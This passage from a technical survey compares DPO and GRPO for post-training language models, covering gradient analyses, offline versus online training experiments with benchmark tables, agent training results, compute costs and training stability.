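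The result also depends on the verifier returning only pass or fail. With graded scores, two-answer GRPO keeps only their order, which is how an overconfident forecast could beat an accurate one in the earlier example.

Both arms of these experiments use GRPO, which trains on newly generated answers, and both omit DPO's comparison to a reference model. The experiments are good evidence that pairs are enough, but they can't show that the DPO and GRPO losses are interchangeable.

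Truong and colleagues prove that, with pass/fail rewards and no clipping, the gradients of GRPO and DPO are both sums of the same pairwise differences, with positive weights. The two sums can still point in different directions if the weights differ, so the paper's conclusion that DPO keeps "the same optimization direction as GRPO" holds only for individual pairs. In the group of eight, the two methods pushed in opposite directions once A's lead exceeded 1.1.

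In *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, Gaikwad (2025) uses a counterexample to argue against the view that GRPO and DPO are equivalent. Four answers have rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If the group contains only the first two, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, a margin of 2. If it contains all four, the margin between the first two is about 0.9. In DPO, the margin between two answers depends only on those answers and the prompt, so no rewriting can turn one objective into the other. The same kind of analysis shows that nine other published methods are DPO in different notation.

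This is right about the objectives, but the effect comes entirely from dividing by the standard deviation. Without the division, the margin is 0.4 in both groups. The division also rescales every margin in a group by the same factor, so it changes how much a prompt counts but not which of its pairs count most. Gaikwad notes that the analysis covers objectives and not the course of training, which can only be studied by training models.

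### Offline, semi-online and online training

Lanchantin and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took math problems from NuminaMath, a public collection, and removed proofs because they are hard to verify, multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the answer, and synthetic problems because their answers may be wrong. This left about 261,000 problems. For DPO, they paired a random right answer with a random wrong one.

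The DPO runs differed in how often the answer-generating model was updated to match the model in training. *Offline* training samples all answers beforehand, *online* training samples new ones at every step, and *semi-online* training does so at longer intervals. With 64 problems per step, an interval of 100 steps covers 6,400 problems.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
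| None beyond the released model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| DPO, resampled every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| DPO, resampled every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| DPO, resampled every step | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

The standard errors are between 1.1 and 1.6 points on Math500 and at least 4 points on AMC23, so the last four rows are too close to rank. All four clearly outperform offline DPO on Math500 and NuminaMath, so resampling every 100 steps was enough to close the gap.

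Fresh samples may not explain all of the improvement, because the semi-online and online DPO runs also updated their reference models, while the offline run kept its original one. Updating the reference model lets the policy move further from its starting point, as it did over the rounds of Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization.

A second experiment avoids that problem, because every DPO run in it kept the reference model fixed. It used 1,000 everyday requests to ChatGPT, scored by a reward model, with the highest- and lowest-scoring answers forming the pair. GPT-4o judged the results:

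| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, resampled every 10 steps | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, resampled every 5 steps | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, resampled every step | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO did better on one benchmark and GRPO on the other, though online DPO led on both with an older GPT-4 judge. The gap between offline and online training is much larger here than in mathematics, but repeated pairs complicate the comparison. Training ran for up to 1,500 steps of 32 requests, or about 48 passes over the data. The offline run saw the same pairs on every pass, while the online run saw new ones. The reward model also favoured long answers, so answers grew longer during online training. The researchers chose among saved versions by a reward adjusted for length.

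They then trained with online DPO on both kinds of task:

| Training data | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 58.7% | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Requests only | 35.0% | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Requests, then mathematics | 54.7% | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then requests | 33.3% | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both at once | 57.3% | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training with the reward model last erased all the gains from the verifier and left the model worse at mathematics than when it started. Training with the verifier last preserved most of the model's skill at both mathematics and everyday requests. Mixing the two from the start lowered the Math500 score by 1.4 points, which is within the noise, and slightly improved the answers to everyday requests. In these experiments, the order of training mattered more than any difference between DPO and GRPO.

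Changing the loss made little difference in mathematics. DPO on every pass–fail pair did no better than DPO on one random pair, and adding the GRPO loss to DPO had no substantial effect. This is roughly what one would expect if all these losses train the model on the same differences between passing and failing responses.

### Studies in which the loss did matter

Adding a likelihood term didn't help Lanchantin and colleagues either, because the probability of their chosen answers never fell much. For Pang and colleagues, such a term improved results more than twice as much as a second round with fresh samples. Changing the loss can therefore matter a great deal if plain DPO makes the right answers less likely.

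Fresh samples don't always bring a large gain. When Chen and colleagues trained for factual precision alone, online GRPO scored less than two points higher than offline DPO. Reinforcement learning had a clearer lead in the forecasting experiments, but DPO's repeated passes over old samples may explain that lead.

Truong and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the choice of loss matters. They trained an agent, built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, that plans, searches the web and runs code over several turns before it answers. GPT-4o checks the final answer against the known one. Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for such agents, assigns the reward for a run's final answer to every turn in that run. The Bamboogle and 2Wiki benchmarks contain questions that require combining several facts, and GAIA contains general assistant tasks.

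| Training | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | GAIA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | 60.0% | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| DPO on whole runs | 61.6% | 61.5% | 21.3% | 30.0% |
| Flow-GRPO | 69.6% | 77.2% | 33.1% | 40.0% |
| DPO on whole runs and single steps | 76.0% | 76.0% | 36.2% | 43.3% |
| The same, with more weight on hard pairs | 81.6% | 81.5% | 41.7% | 50.0% |

DPO on whole runs trailed Flow-GRPO by 8 to 16 points, although both learned from fresh runs. Their labels differed slightly, because the DPO ranking subtracted a little for tool calls and length. If all four runs on a question failed, the one with the smallest deduction could still become the chosen run, whereas Flow-GRPO would have learned nothing from that question. Truong and colleagues also set β to 0.001, a hundredth of the value that Lanchantin and colleagues used for DPO on mathematics. With β this small, the weight DPO gives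 each pair barely depends on what the policy has already learned.

For the fourth row, the researchers matched each step of the successful run with a similar step of the failed one, judging similarity by the action, the tool and the agent's notes. They applied the DPO loss to each matched pair. The labels still came only from the final outcome, so a good step in a failed run counted as the worse of its pair. Even so, this brought DPO level with Flow-GRPO on 2Wiki and ahead of it elsewhere. On long tasks, the unit of comparison seems to matter more than whether the method is DPO or reinforcement learning. The evidence that fresh samples matter more than the loss is strongest for models of about 8 billion parameters giving single answers to mathematics problems and chat requests.

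### What each method costs

Sampling takes up much of the compute in reinforcement learning. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GRPO uses less memory than PPO because it has no value model, but that it needs more sampling, typically in groups of 64 or more for stable training. DeepSeekMath, the 2024 project that introduced GRPO, used groups of 64. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) likewise found that larger groups made training less volatile.

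More recent results suggest that groups of 64 are far larger than necessary. In the mathematics experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, GRPO reached 55.7% on Math500 with groups of 4, 58.1% with groups of 8 and 57.6% with groups of 12. Wu and colleagues needed groups of only 2.

DPO still requires sampling several answers per prompt to find one that passes and one that fails. Its training step then processes only those two, so it needs less computation and memory. However, DPO always needs the reference model's probabilities, which a developer can compute once and store if the pairs are fixed. GRPO without a KL penalty doesn't need a reference model.

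A slow metric favours semi-online or offline training. Suppose scoring takes two minutes, the developer has enough machines to score all waiting answers in parallel, and training takes 1,000 steps. Online training would wait for scores 1,000 times, or about 33 hours. Resampling every 100 steps would require waiting only ten times, or 20 minutes. Both runs would score the same number of answers, so resampling less often saves time but not money. To save money on an expensive metric, the developer has to reuse pairs, which risks overfitting.

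Agents have the same problem on a larger scale, since one run may involve many searches and programs. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that semi-online training would suit agents because the model can keep learning while long runs finish. Truong and colleagues' method samples at least four new runs for every question, as many as a GRPO group of four, although they present DPO as a way to avoid repeated sampling.

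DPO can directly use records of tasks that can't be repeated, such as a company's records of an older agent's successes and failures. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that DPO's optimum generally depends on how the answers were sampled. With independent pass/fail outcomes, the log-odds reward removes that dependence in theory, but only if the records cover the answers that the new policy might give.

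GRPO isn't limited to fresh samples either. Yao and colleagues, in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, derive two ways to adapt such methods to older data. One limits the size of updates, and the other selects which samples to train on. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, combine fresh answers scored by a reward model with fixed preference pairs in one loss, using the pairs as an anchor. In safety training, where no verifier was available, the combination reduced exploitation of the reward model.

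Neither method is reliably stable. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training diverge suddenly. This happened less often when they raised a constant in the optimiser that damps updates when gradients are tiny. In online DPO on mathematics, keeping the reference model fixed could make answers become very short, apparently because short answers were more often right at the start. On everyday requests, training was too unstable to use when they resampled answers only every 100 steps.

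Online training with a verifier also made the model's next-token choices much less varied, under both DPO and GRPO. This can hurt later rounds, because near-identical answers tend to pass or fail together, which leaves fewer preference pairs. Adding a reward for variety did not reliably prevent this loss of variety.

### Where developers still use outcome-ranked DPO

In 2024, general models such as Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 were trained partly on outcome-ranked pairs. DeepSeek R1 then changed how models are usually trained to reason. Lanchantin and colleagues describe GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, as widely used since its success in training models that reason before they answer. Turtel and colleagues, who work on forecasting, also switched from DPO to reinforcement learning within a year.

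DPO is still common in recent model reports, but often with labels that don't measure outcomes. Among the models described earlier, Phoenix-VL 1.5, CantoneseLLM v2 and LLM-jp-4 were trained with DPO on pairs ranked by reward models or LLM judges, and Index SLM was trained without DPO for mathematics or code.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* and *Skill Weaving* are exceptions, since both rank answers by checking them. The sample of reports is small, and the companies with the strongest models publish little about their post-training, so outcome-ranked DPO may be more or less common than it is in these reports.

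The method also survives in specialised models with little data, such as *Q-Reflector*.
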